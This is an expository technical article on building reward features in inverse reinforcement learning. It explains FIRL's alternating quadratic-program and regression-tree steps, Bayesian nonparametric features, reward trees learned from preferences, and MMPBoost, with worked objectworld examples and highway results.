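# Constructing Reward Features from Demonstrations in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

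## Why a learned reward needs features

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from examples of how it behaves. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in, with higher numbers for better situations. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

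Writing the reward function is often the hard part. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a busy motorway. A designer might reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but that leaves out the gap to the cars in front and behind, and balancing these aims takes a lot of trial and error. Recordings of people merging are easier to get, and IRL learns a reward from them. In one early application, researchers learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features (measurable properties of the flight) and used the resulting reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, know of learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips.

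In most IRL methods, a person decides before learning starts which features the reward can depend on. Some methods build features during inference instead. Levine, Popovic and Koltun (2010) introduced FIRL, which grows a regression tree. Choi and Kim's *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced BNP-FIRL, which treats the features as unknowns in a Bayesian model.

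### The model of behaviour

IRL methods usually describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s) for each state, and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps away counts as 0.9³, or about 0.73.

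A policy π picks an action in every state. Its value V(s) is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π from then on:

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)

The Q function gives the reward the agent can expect if it takes action a first and then follows π.

Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. Its Q function is written Q∗, and in each state s an optimal agent takes an action a with the largest Q∗(s, a).

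In an IRL problem, the learner has the whole MDP except the reward r, plus demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and the actions an expert took in them. The task is to find a reward under which those actions have high Q∗ values. A visit to a state is only indirect evidence that the state is good, because an expert may cross a bad state to reach a good one. Many rewards also explain the same behaviour equally well. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

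### One number per state

The most direct way to represent an unknown reward is a table with one free number for each state, or 1,024 numbers for a grid of 32 by 32 cells. Such a table can represent any reward that depends only on the state, so it can fit the demonstrations at least as well as any other reward of that kind.

With 16 demonstrations of eight steps each, an expert visits at most 128 of the 1,024 cells. The only evidence about the other 896 or more is that the expert did not visit them in these demonstrations. Nothing in the table links an unvisited cell to a visited one that resembles it.

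A new environment makes this worse. Suppose that the reward depends on objects in the grid, and that someone moves them. The entry for row 5, column 7 was high because certain objects were near that cell, so the high entry is now in the wrong place. If the new grid is larger, some cells have no entry at all. Levine, Popović and Koltun likewise point out in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011) that rewards fitted directly to the demonstrations are unlikely to have meaningful structure and do not carry over to new state spaces.

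Rawat and Rust describe an extreme case in which the reward depends on the action as well as the state and equals log π(a | s), the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes action a in state s. If agents choose actions with probability proportional to the exponential of the Q value, as in their model, this reward reproduces the expert's behaviour perfectly. It does so because it already encodes the expert's policy. The expert's usual action has the highest immediate reward, and the agent has no reason to plan ahead. If the transition probabilities change, for example because the floor becomes slippery, the expert might well take another route, but an agent with this reward would choose exactly as before.

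This matters because transfer is a major reason to learn a reward at all. A simpler alternative is behaviour cloning, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes as supervised learning of a direct mapping from states to actions. A cloned policy's small errors lead the agent into states that the demonstrations never covered, where it makes more errors. Arora and Doshi, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue that a reward transfers better than a policy, since even a small change in the noise of the transitions can make a policy useless. That seems right for a reward that depends on recognisable properties of a state. A table of the true rewards would also still be correct if the noise changed, but it would not transfer if the states themselves changed.

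### Rewards as weighted sums

The usual remedy is to describe each state by features that also make sense elsewhere, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and to write the reward as a weighted sum of them:

r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_K φ_K(s)

In matrix form this is r = Φw, where Φ has one row per state and one column per feature, and w is the vector of K weights. The learner has to estimate only these K numbers from the demonstrations, however many states there are. To move the reward to a new environment, one recomputes Φ for the new states and keeps w.

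The linear form also simplifies learning. A policy's value becomes the weighted sum of the discounted feature totals it accumulates, so a method can compare policies by their totals. Arora and Doshi note that the number of demonstrations needed by an early algorithm of this type, by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, depends on the number of features, not the size of the state space.

Researchers still use linear rewards. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, defend them partly with the reasons Ng and Russell gave in 2000, including that linear rewards keep the computation feasible and that any nonlinearity can go into the features. Someone then has to build that nonlinearity into the features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) adopts a linear reward and notes that the approach assumes the relevant features are known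 before deployment. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) calls the choice of features critical to which rewards a robot can learn. That paper and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) both mention that features can come from a person, learning or a language model, but then assume that a candidate set is available.

If a feature is missing, no choice of weights will make up for it. Arora and Doshi add that the features must separate the different things the expert cares about. Less obviously, the weighted sum can fail to express the reward even when a person has supplied every relevant property.

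### The objectworld rule

Objectworld is a test environment from the 2011 paper by Levine and colleagues. Choi and Kim later used a simpler version of it. The agent lives on a square grid and can step north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. Each action has a 30% chance of failing and moving the agent in a random direction. Coloured objects lie at random places on the grid, and only two of the colours affect the reward. Two yes-or-no properties of a cell are enough to state the rule:

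- a: the nearest object of colour 1 is closer than 3 cells.
- b: the nearest object of colour 2 is closer than 2 cells.

The reward is 1 if both a and b hold, −2 if a holds without b, and 0 otherwise. So being near colour 1 is good if colour 2 is also close by and bad if it isn't, while being near colour 2 alone makes no difference.

Atomic features are simple properties, like a and b, that a person supplies and that are either true (1) or false (0) of a state. We can check whether a weighted sum of a and b plus a constant, w₀ + w_a·a + w_b·b, can produce this reward by going through the four possible combinations of a and b.

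When neither property holds, the reward is 0, so w₀ = 0. When only b holds, the reward is still 0, so w_b = 0. When only a holds, the reward is −2, so w_a = −2. A cell where both properties hold would then have a reward of 0 − 2 + 0 = −2, but the rule requires 1, so no weights can fit the rule.

A rough fit would be enough if it led the agent to behave correctly, but it would get the preferences wrong too. For the agent to prefer a cell with both properties to a cell with only a, w_b has to be positive. For it to prefer an empty cell to a cell with only a, w_a has to be negative. But with w_a negative, a cell with only b scores higher than a cell with both, so the agent ranks the neighbourhood of a lone colour-2 object, which is worth nothing, above the cells that are worth 1.

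Adding more distance thresholds does not help. A weighted sum of thresholds is always a function of the distance to colour 1, plus a function of the distance to colour 2, and so on, so it cannot represent the reward here, where the effect of one distance depends on another. The extra features may happen to single out the right cells in a particular grid, but that fit is likely to fail once the objects move.

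What does help is combining the properties before weighting them. A literal is an atomic feature or its negation, such as b or ¬b ("not b"). A composite feature is a conjunction of literals, true only when all of them are true. Two composite features, a∧b ("a and b") and a∧¬b ("a and not b"), reproduce the rule exactly with weights 1 and −2:

| a | b | True reward | a∧b | a∧¬b | 1·(a∧b) − 2·(a∧¬b) |
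|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The reward is still r = Φw, and only the columns of Φ have changed. Other columns also work, such as a with weight −2 and a∧b with weight 3, which give the same four values.

FIRL and BNP-FIRL both build composite features like these. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which uses a neural network instead, describes the two methods as extending linear rewards to a limited set of nonlinear ones, though the limit is a practical one. Any reward that depends only on the atomic features can be written as a weighted sum of conjunctions, with one conjunction for each possible combination of true and false values. But a reward that needs thousands of conjunctions is hardly easier to learn than a table, so the approach relies on the expert's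 preferences being fairly simple given the right combinations.

### Too many candidates to list

There are too many conjunctions to put them all into Φ and learn the weights as usual. Each atomic feature can be present, negated or absent in a conjunction, so M atomic features give 3ᴹ conjunctions. This count includes the empty conjunction, which is true everywhere and acts as the constant.

Choi and Kim give the learner one atomic feature for each combination of colour and whole-number distance, up to the width of the grid. With 4 colours and 32 distances, M is 128 and 3ᴹ is about 10⁶¹. In the original objectworld, each object has an inner and an outer colour, which doubles M for the same number of colours.

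Many of these formulas are equivalent or contradictory. "Closer than 2 and closer than 3" is the same as "closer than 2", and nothing is closer than 2 but not closer than 3. For a single colour, the 32 thresholds divide distance into 33 bands, and every conjunction that is not contradictory picks out one of the 33 × 34 / 2 = 561 runs of neighbouring bands. Four colours therefore give 561⁴ different formulas, or about 10¹¹.

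That is far fewer than 10⁶¹, but still about a hundred billion columns for a reward that needs two. Testing every pair would take more than 150 million years at a million pairs a second, because there are about 5 × 10²¹ of them. In practice it would take even longer, since judging a candidate reward generally means solving the MDP for it. The reduction from 10⁶¹ was also possible only because distance thresholds overlap. Logically unrelated properties, such as whether a road is one-way and whether the next turn is to the left, allow no such reduction. So a method has to use the demonstrations to guide its search for useful conjunctions, and leave nearly all of the candidates unexamined.

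It also has to decide how many to keep. Nobody knows in advance that the objectworld reward needs two composite features and not one or twenty. If a designer fixes K too low, the model cannot express the reward, and if K is too high, the surplus features can end up fitting accidents in the demonstrations. FIRL and BNP-FIRL are nonparametric, which means that the number of features is not fixed in advance and can grow with the data. (The name is a little misleading, since such models have plenty of parameters.)

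A regression tree splits states on one atomic feature at a time and assigns one reward to each leaf, or end point. A tree with no splits has a single leaf and gives every state the same reward. If the demonstrations suggest that a matters, the tree splits on a. If b also matters among the states where a holds, that branch splits again. The tree then has three leaves, ¬a, a∧b and a∧¬b, with rewards 0, 1 and −2. Each leaf is a conjunction of the feature values on the path to it, so every split adds a feature.

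BNP-FIRL starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible feature sets before accounting for any demonstrations. The prior favours sparse feature sets but puts no upper limit on K, the number of features. The demonstrations then shift the probability towards particular numbers of features and particular formulas. Choi and Kim acknowledge that there are at most 3ᴹ distinct formulas, but their prior can treat K as unbounded because it allows the same formula to appear more than once.

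In both methods, only the number of composite features can grow. The M atomic features stay fixed, and a person still has to supply them. In objectworld, a learner without the threshold "closer than 2 cells" for colour 2 could not form b, so searching over conjunctions of the remaining features would not recover the exact rule.

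## Growing reward features with a regression tree

FIRL, short for "feature construction for inverse reinforcement learning", takes an MDP without its reward, a set of demonstrations and a large collection of atomic features. It returns a reward function and the composite features it built. One can use the reward to compute an action for every state, including states that no demonstration visited.

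Missing features are easy to identify once the reward is known, but inferring a sensible reward from a few demonstrations requires features. FIRL handles this circularity by alternating between two steps. The optimization step holds the features fixed and looks for a reward for every state. The fitting step then holds those rewards fixed and builds new features that describe them better. In the first round there are no composite features yet, so the algorithm can only represent a reward that is the same in every state.

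### The optimization step

The optimization step solves a quadratic program, a problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. Such problems are convenient because a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The unknowns are a reward r(s) and a value V(s) for each state, which makes 2,048 numbers for a grid of 32 by 32 cells. Written for a reward that depends only on the state, the program is:

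minimise ‖r − Pr‖²

subject to

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every demonstrated pair (s, a)

V(s) ≥ r(s) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state s and every action a

The matrix P projects the reward onto the current features, so Pr is the weighted sum of those features closest to r. Because FIRL's features never overlap, P replaces each state's reward with the mean reward of all the states that share its feature. If three states share a feature and have rewards 1, 1 and 4, the projection gives each of them 2, and the squared differences add 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 to the objective.

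The constraints tie the reward to the demonstrations. The equality requires the expert's action to achieve the full value of the state, and the inequality prevents any other action from achieving more. In a true value function, V(s) equals the best action's value in every state. Enforcing that condition would introduce a maximum and make the problem much harder to solve, so the program only requires V to be at least as large as the true value.

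If transitions are deterministic and each demonstration ends in a state where the expert stays put, this shortcut still guarantees that the expert is optimal. Along a demonstration, V then equals what the expert collects, and since V is also an upper bound on what any policy can collect, no policy does better. The guarantee fails with random transitions because the expert's action may lead to a state that no demonstration covers, where nothing stops V from being too high. The program can then accept a reward under which the expert's action looks optimal only because the value of a later state is inflated. A demonstration that stops midway causes the same problem at its last state.

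The all-zero reward also satisfies these constraints, with an objective of zero. Cevher's *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning* lists this trivial solution among the basic difficulties of IRL. A margin rules it out by requiring the expert's action to beat the alternatives by at least some ε > 0 in states that the demonstrations cover.

The reward must be free to leave the span of the current features, which is the set of rewards that weighted sums of them can produce. In the first round, the span contains only constant rewards. A constant reward makes all actions equally good, so no action can win by the required margin, and a program restricted to the span would have no solution. Relaxing the constraints would make it possible to choose the best constant reward, but this would not show which feature to add.

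FIRL keeps the reward consistent with the demonstrations and as close to the features as possible, whereas most IRL methods restrict the reward to what the features can express, even if it then matches the demonstrations less closely. Where r(s) is far from its average, the current features are too coarse to explain what the expert did. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) points out that this step covers the entire state space. It therefore reveals when a feature that explains one stretch of a demonstration would draw the agent off course elsewhere.

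### The fitting step

The new rewards are one number per state, with all the weaknesses of a table. The fitting step compresses them with a regression tree. Domke, in *Statistical Machine Learning Notes 12*, defines such a tree as a function that is constant on each of several disjoint regions Rₘ:

f(x) = Σₘ cₘ I[x ∈ Rₘ]

Here I[x ∈ Rₘ] is 1 if x lies in region m and 0 otherwise. This is already a linear reward, with the indicators as features and the constants cₘ as weights.

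The tree starts with all the states in one region. For each atomic feature, the algorithm tries splitting the region into states where the feature is true and states where it is false, then sums the squared differences between each state's reward and the mean reward on its side. It keeps the split with the smallest sum and repeats the procedure within each part.

Each leaf, as the conjunction of the answers on the path to it, becomes a composite feature for the next optimization step.

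The sum of squares that guides the splits is also the objective of the quadratic program. The optimization step reduces it by changing the rewards while the regions stay fixed, and the fitting step reduces it by choosing new regions for those rewards.

FIRL fits a new tree to the latest rewards in each round, so the features can become coarser as well as finer. A region whose rewards vary a lot gets more splits. If an earlier round separated two regions but their rewards no longer differ, separating them doesn't improve the fit, so the new tree in effect merges them.

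A leaf needs no further splitting if replacing its rewards with their mean leaves the expert's actions optimal. Splitting until the rewards in every leaf were uniform would mostly fit the tree to arbitrary details of the latest reward solution. The overall loop is finished once the features can exactly represent a reward that satisfies all the constraints.

### One iteration on the objectworld rule

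We can follow the arithmetic for the objectworld rule (1 for a∧b, −2 for a∧¬b, 0 elsewhere) in a small world with three separate rooms. Each room has a centre cell and four arms, and each arm connects only to its centre. Property a holds only in the three centres, while property b holds in every cell of room 1 and nowhere else. Moves never fail, and the agent can always stay where it is.

The expert starts once in each arm of each room. In room 1, it walks to the centre and stays there. In rooms 2 and 3, it never moves. This is optimal under the rule, since the reward at the centre is 1 in room 1 and −2 in the other two rooms.

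Take room 1 first. The expert stays in the centre for good, so V(centre) = r(centre) / (1 − γ). From an arm it moves to the centre, so V(arm) = r(arm) + γ V(centre). Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves

V(centre) − V(arm) = r(centre) − r(arm)

For the expert's choice to win by the margin, this difference must be at least ε/γ. With ε equal to γ, the centre's reward must be at least 1 higher than each arm's. In rooms 2 and 3, the four arms are interchangeable, and the constraints reduce to requiring that each arm's reward be at least 1 higher than its centre's.

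The starting feature covers all 15 cells, so the program looks for rewards as close as possible to one overall mean. It achieves this by moving the single centre of a room a long way and the four arms a little. Setting the mean to 0, the solution is:

| Cells | Number | a | b | Reward in the solution | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of room 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Arms of room 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
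| Centres of rooms 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.8 | −2 |
| Arms of rooms 2 and 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The squared distances of the rewards from their mean add up to 2.4. Splitting on b would not reduce this sum, because the rewards average 0 both in room 1 and in the other two rooms. Splitting on a reduces it to about 2.13, because the three centres have a mean of −0.27 and the twelve arms have a mean of 0.07. The tree therefore splits on a.

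These two leaves cannot explain the demonstrations, because with every centre at −0.27 and every arm at 0.07, the agent would avoid the centre of room 1, where the expert goes. The branch where a holds therefore needs another split. Splitting it on b separates the centre of room 1, at 0.8, from the other two centres, at −0.8, and leaves no error in that branch.

The rewards in the arms still vary between −0.2 and 0.2. A split on b would remove this variation too, but it isn't needed. If all the arms get their mean reward of 0.07, the agent still prefers the centre in room 1 (0.8 against 0.07) and the arms in the other rooms (0.07 against −0.8). So the tree stops with three leaves: ¬a, a∧b and a∧¬b.

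In the next round, rewards of 0, 1 and −1 for these leaves satisfy every constraint and lie in the span of the features, so the objective is zero and the loop can end. The true rewards of 0, 1 and −2 would do equally well. FIRL has found the right features and the right ranking, but these demonstrations contain no information about how bad a∧¬b is. Learning that would require demonstrations that involve a trade-off, such as whether the expert crosses a bad cell to avoid a long detour.

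### Carrying the features to a new environment

The three leaves don't refer to any particular room, so the reward transfers to a new grid like any other feature-based reward. Levine and colleagues require only that the atomic features be well defined in the new environment.

In a demonstration of transfer on a simulated highway, FIRL learned from one stretch of road and then drove on another. When the expert drove lawfully in this task, FIRL's policy chose a different action from the expert's 22.9% of the time.

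However, a feature can be well defined in a new grid without being meaningful there. "The nearest object of colour 1 is closer than 3 cells" means the same thing in any objectworld. "The cell lies to the right of column 12" is also well defined in any wide enough grid. If the good cells in the demonstration grid all happened to be on the right, the tree might explain the demonstrations with a single split on that feature. The tree has no information about which kind of property the person supplying the features considered more portable.

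### What the method takes for granted

FIRL requires a complete and correct model of the transitions because its quadratic program uses the outcome of each action in each state. It also has to list the states, which is impossible if they are continuous, such as the exact positions and speeds of a robot's joints. A person can divide such quantities into bins, but the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of quantities. Levine and Koltun, two of the three people behind FIRL and GPIRL, later took a different approach to continuous problems in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*. They approximate the reward around the demonstrated paths, which makes the method usable in domains where even computing a full policy is impractical.

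That later method also drops the assumption that the demonstrations are globally optimal, which FIRL depends on heavily. In their 2011 paper on GPIRL, which models the reward with a Gaussian process, Levine and colleagues observe that margin-based methods of constructing features assume the expert behaves optimally.

In the three-room example, a single mistake by the expert can leave no reward that satisfies all the demonstrations. Suppose the expert walks from an arm of room 1 to the centre on one occasion, but is distracted and stays in the same arm on another. One demonstration requires the centre to be better than the arm by a margin, and the other requires the opposite, so no reward satisfies both. The same conflict can arise without a mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via* (2025), which revisits an early convex formulation of IRL by Ng and Russell, warns that the original program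 becomes infeasible when an expert alternates between conflicting subgoals, and describes this as a common case when the demonstrations are sequences of states and actions.

The standard fix is to let the program violate constraints for a penalty, which restores a solution but requires someone to choose the size of the penalty. If it is too small, the reward fails to reflect real preferences, and if it is too large, the program fits the reward to mistakes and the tree may add a feature to explain them.

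Choosing one split at a time causes a different problem. If we remove room 3 from the example, one good centre and one bad one remain. The rewards in the solution stay the same, but now the two centres average 0, and so do the eight arms. Splitting on a or b alone no longer reduces the error, although the two together explain all the rewards. Any irrelevant feature that happens to single out one of the arms reduces the error slightly, so a tree that always takes the best immediate split would choose it over both a and b. The tree can still find the rule further down, but only after dividing the states unnecessarily. In a world with 128 atomic features, one of them is quite likely to reduce the error by chance in this way.

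### One leaf per state

The leaves of a tree never overlap, so each state gets its whole reward from a single leaf. This suits the objectworld rule, where one property changes how another affects the reward, but it works badly for preferences whose effects add up.

A driver might dislike tolls, dislike unpaved roads and like a view, with a reward for each road that is the sum of these three judgements. Three atomic features with three weights represent this reward exactly. A regression tree has to split on tolls first, then on paving in both branches, then on the view in all four resulting branches, which produces eight leaves, one for each combination.

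In general, let the reward be a sum of k rules,

r(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + w_k f_k(s)

where each fᵢ is a different atomic feature, no weight is zero, and all combinations of true and false occur. Suppose that some path in the tree never asks about fᵢ. Its leaf then contains two states that differ only in fᵢ, and their rewards differ by wᵢ. But the leaf can give them only one number, so the tree is wrong about at least one of them. An exact tree must therefore ask about all k features on every path, which takes 2ᵏ leaves.

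| Rules that add up | Additive features | Leaves in an exact tree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,576 |

With ten rules, the tree has 1,024 leaves, as many as a 32 by 32 grid has cells. The gap between leaves and features is wider when the rules are themselves conjunctions. If the reward is the sum of k copies of the objectworld rule, each with its own pair of colours, 2k composite features are enough to represent it. An exact tree needs at least 3ᵏ leaves, because each copy has three distinct outcomes. For k = 10, that is 59,049 leaves compared with 20 features.

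The main drawback is that the tree needs more demonstrations. An additive model can use every demonstration that involves a toll road to estimate the driver's dislike of tolls. The tree spreads that dislike over four pairs of leaves, so demonstrations on paved roads with a view don't help estimate it for unpaved roads without one. If the demonstrations never cover some combination of features, the tree's estimate for that combination is a guess.

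FIRL can use fewer leaves when an approximate reward already produces the right behaviour, since it doesn't have to distinguish combinations that never affect a decision. If a driver always refuses toll roads, the tree needs no further splits on the toll-road branch. When preferences trade off against each other, the number of leaves is a serious obstacle. BNP-FIRL avoids it because Choi and Kim make the reward a linear function of conjunctions that can overlap, so several can contribute to the reward of the same state.

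### Reward trees learned from comparisons

Later work learned reward trees from preferences instead of demonstrations. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person compares two trajectories (recorded sequences of behaviour) and says which is better. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learn a reward tree from these judgements. Their algorithm actively chooses which comparisons to ask for, and it learns while the agent is still being trained. They tested it with synthetic and human feedback and report that it needed relatively few samples in several environments.

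The arithmetic is simpler than in FIRL. Under a tree, the return of a trajectory (its total reward, leaving discounting aside) depends only on how many steps it spends in each leaf:

G = n₁c₁ + n₂c₂ + … + n_L c_L

where nₘ is the number of steps in leaf m and cₘ is the reward of that leaf. With the objectworld rewards, a trajectory that spends six steps in a∧b and two in a∧¬b has a return of 6 − 4 = 2. One that spends all eight steps in ¬a has a return of 0, so a person who follows the rule should prefer the first. A common way to allow for inconsistent answers is to assume that the person prefers trajectory i to trajectory j with probability 1 / (1 + exp(Gⱼ − Gᵢ)). Equal returns then give even odds, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%.

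This removes two of FIRL's requirements. The learner does not need a model of the environment to infer the reward, because adding up the rewards along a recorded trajectory does not involve the transition probabilities. It also does not need demonstrations of good behaviour, since a comparison between two poor attempts is informative too. However, a person has to answer the questions, and each answer provides at most one bit of information.

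*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds the tree in four stages. The algorithm uses the comparisons to estimate a return for each trajectory, then predicts a reward for each leaf, grows the tree, and prunes it. As in FIRL, the algorithm computes target numbers first, then looks for a compact tree that fits them.

*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* uses splits on one feature at a time, so a person can follow the path behind any particular reward. It rejects the available methods for training the whole tree at once by gradient descent because they produce splits that combine several features, such as "0.3 × speed + 0.7 × height is greater than 5", which are far harder to interpret when there are many features.

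That readability is the main argument for reward trees in this line of work. It presents them as a middle way between linear rewards, which can express too little, and neural networks, which are too complex to interpret. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) found the trees broadly competitive with neural networks on difficult, high-dimensional tasks, and robust when the preference data were limited or corrupted. However, a tree that has to represent many additive preferences exactly still needs 2ᵏ leaves, which makes it hard to read.

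## Adding reward features by boosting

A single regression tree needs many leaves to represent preferences that add up, but a sum of small trees can represent them easily. For the driver who judges roads by tolls, paving and view, three trees with one split each are enough. Boosting, a general machine learning technique, builds such sums. It trains a simple predictor, adds it to the model with some weight, then trains the next one on what the model still gets wrong. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists boosting alongside deep networks and Gaussian processes as a way to learn nonlinear rewards.

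### Maximum margin planning

The boosting method MMPBoost extends a linear method called maximum margin planning (MMP), which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, applied to route planning for outdoor robots. MMP works with costs, which are negative rewards, and looks for weights that make each demonstrated path cheaper than every alternative. The margin grows with the difference between the two paths:

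cost(demonstrated path) ≤ cost(other path) − loss(other path)

In the simplest version, the loss of a path is the number of cells on it that the expert did not visit. There are too many paths to check one by one, but if the inequality holds for the path with the smallest cost minus loss, it holds for all paths. To find that path, MMP subtracts 1 from the cost of every cell off the demonstrated path and runs an ordinary route-finding algorithm such as A*. It then raises the weights of features that are more common on the planned path than on the demonstrated one, lowers the weights of those that are less common, and plans again. MMP allows violations of the margin but penalizes them.

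### Turning a planning error into a feature

If the features are too poor, no weights will make the planner follow the expert. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, introduced MMPBoost, which uses the remaining errors to build a new feature. Each round has five steps:

1. Fit the weights of the current features with MMP.
2. Subtract the loss from the resulting costs and plan a path.
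3. Label the cells on the planned path +1 and the cells on the demonstrated path −1.
4. Train a classifier, such as a small decision tree, to predict these labels from the features that a person supplied.
5. Apply the classifier to every cell of every map and add its output as a new feature.

Suppose the only supplied feature is the brightness of a cell in an aerial photograph, which is 0.2 for bushes, 0.5 for road and 0.8 for rock. The expert follows a road for 12 cells instead of cutting across 8 cells of bushes and rock. A linear cost rises with brightness, falls with it or stays constant, so it cannot give road the lowest cost of the three. If MMP learns a cost of 3 for every cell, the road route has a total cost of 36 and the shortcut has a total of 24, so the planner takes the shortcut.

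The classifier now has 8 bush and rock cells labeled +1 and 12 road cells labeled −1. A tree with two splits, at 0.35 and 0.65, separates them. If MMP gives this feature a weight of 2, each road cell costs 3 − 2 = 1 and every other cell costs 5. The road now costs 12 in total and the shortcut costs 40. Subtracting the shortcut's loss of 8 leaves 32, which is still more than the road's cost.

Ratliff and colleagues found something similar with real images. They supplied a greyscale overhead image, five blurred copies of it and a constant. The best cost function that linear MMP found was nearly uniform, so its planner produced straight paths. The first feature that MMPBoost added was largely a road detector, and its planner did much better on a region outside the training data. MMPBoost even outperformed a version of linear MMP that had additional features hand-engineered for this imagery.

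### Lawful and outlaw drivers

That experiment had only seven supplied features, all from the same image. FIRL is meant for large collections in which many features are irrelevant. Levine and colleagues compared the two methods under those conditions on their simulated highway, using two experts who both drive fast on average. The "lawful" driver avoids speeding in the right lane, and the "outlaw" driver avoids speeding near police cars.

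Levine and colleagues ran MMPBoost for 8 rounds with trees of depth 5, after trying a variety of settings. They also built two variants and ran each for 16 rounds. Both variants start from a single feature and can use the others only through the classifiers. MMPBoost (S) starts with an indicator for speed 1, and MMPBoost (L) starts with one for the middle lane.

In the results, the misprediction rate is the share of actions that differ from the expert's. The feature distance is how far the policy's average feature totals are from the expert's.

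| Policy | Lawful: mispredicted | Lawful: feature distance | Lawful: average speed | Outlaw: mispredicted | Outlaw: feature distance | Outlaw: average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.410 | 0% | 0 | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| MMPBoost (S) | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| MMPBoost (L) | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 | 25.6% | 0.067 | 1.795 |
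| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.056 |
| Linear MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

Standard MMPBoost did no better than linear MMP here. Under both methods, the car drives a short distance and then slows to speed 1.

The misprediction rates understate the differences between the methods. For the lawful driver, FIRL's rate is only about four percentage points lower than MMPBoost's, but its feature distance is less than a quarter as large. Average speed can also mislead. MMPBoost (S) matches the lawful expert's average speed to three decimal places, unlike FIRL, yet its lawful policy sometimes speeds in the right lane. Its outlaw policy frequently speeds near police cars. MMPBoost (L) makes similar mistakes. Its lawful policy drives at speed 4 in the right lane, and its outlaw policy often drives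 at speed 3 or 4 near police. The lawful policy also eventually slows to speed 1 and stays there.

MMPBoost (S) also had an advantage. Levine and colleagues chose its starting feature because the other algorithms' most common error was driving at speed 1, and they expected this variant to do best.

### Two paths or the whole state space

Levine and colleagues give two reasons for these failures. MMPBoost has no mechanism for selecting features, so irrelevant ones overwhelm it from the start. Its classifiers also use only the demonstrated and planned paths, whereas FIRL's optimization step uses the entire state space.

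The single-feature variants test the first reason. Starting from the speed feature reduced lawful mispredictions from 27.2% to 24.1%, but the feature distance was still more than three times FIRL's. Withholding the irrelevant features at the start therefore closes only part of the gap.

An example with a 100-cell map shows how the second reason could matter. The planned path has 8 cells whose cost should rise, and the demonstrated path has 12 cells whose cost should fall. The demonstrations give no reason to change the cost of the other 80. The feature "road" holds in the 12 demonstrated cells and 3 others, while an irrelevant feature, "north of the river", holds in the 8 planned cells and 42 others. Either feature separates the two paths perfectly, so the classifier could choose either one.

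FIRL fits its tree to all 100 cells. If we simplify its targets to +1 for the planned cells, −1 for the demonstrated cells and 0 for the rest, the squared error before any split is 19.84. A split on "road" reduces it to 9.65, while a split on "north of the river" reduces it only to 15.84, because it groups the 8 planned cells with 42 that need no change. Including the unvisited cells therefore penalizes features that are too broad, but it doesn't rule out irrelevant features that are too narrow. For example, a feature that held in exactly the 12 demonstrated cells would reduce the error more than "road" does.

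The explanation is plausible, but MMPBoost uses more information than "two paths" suggests. The classifier pools the paths from all the demonstrations, and the planner searches the whole map. If a bad feature gives a distant shortcut too low a cost, the planner can find that shortcut in a later round, and the next classifier can correct the cost. A cost that is too high in an unvisited area is harder to correct because the planner avoids the area.

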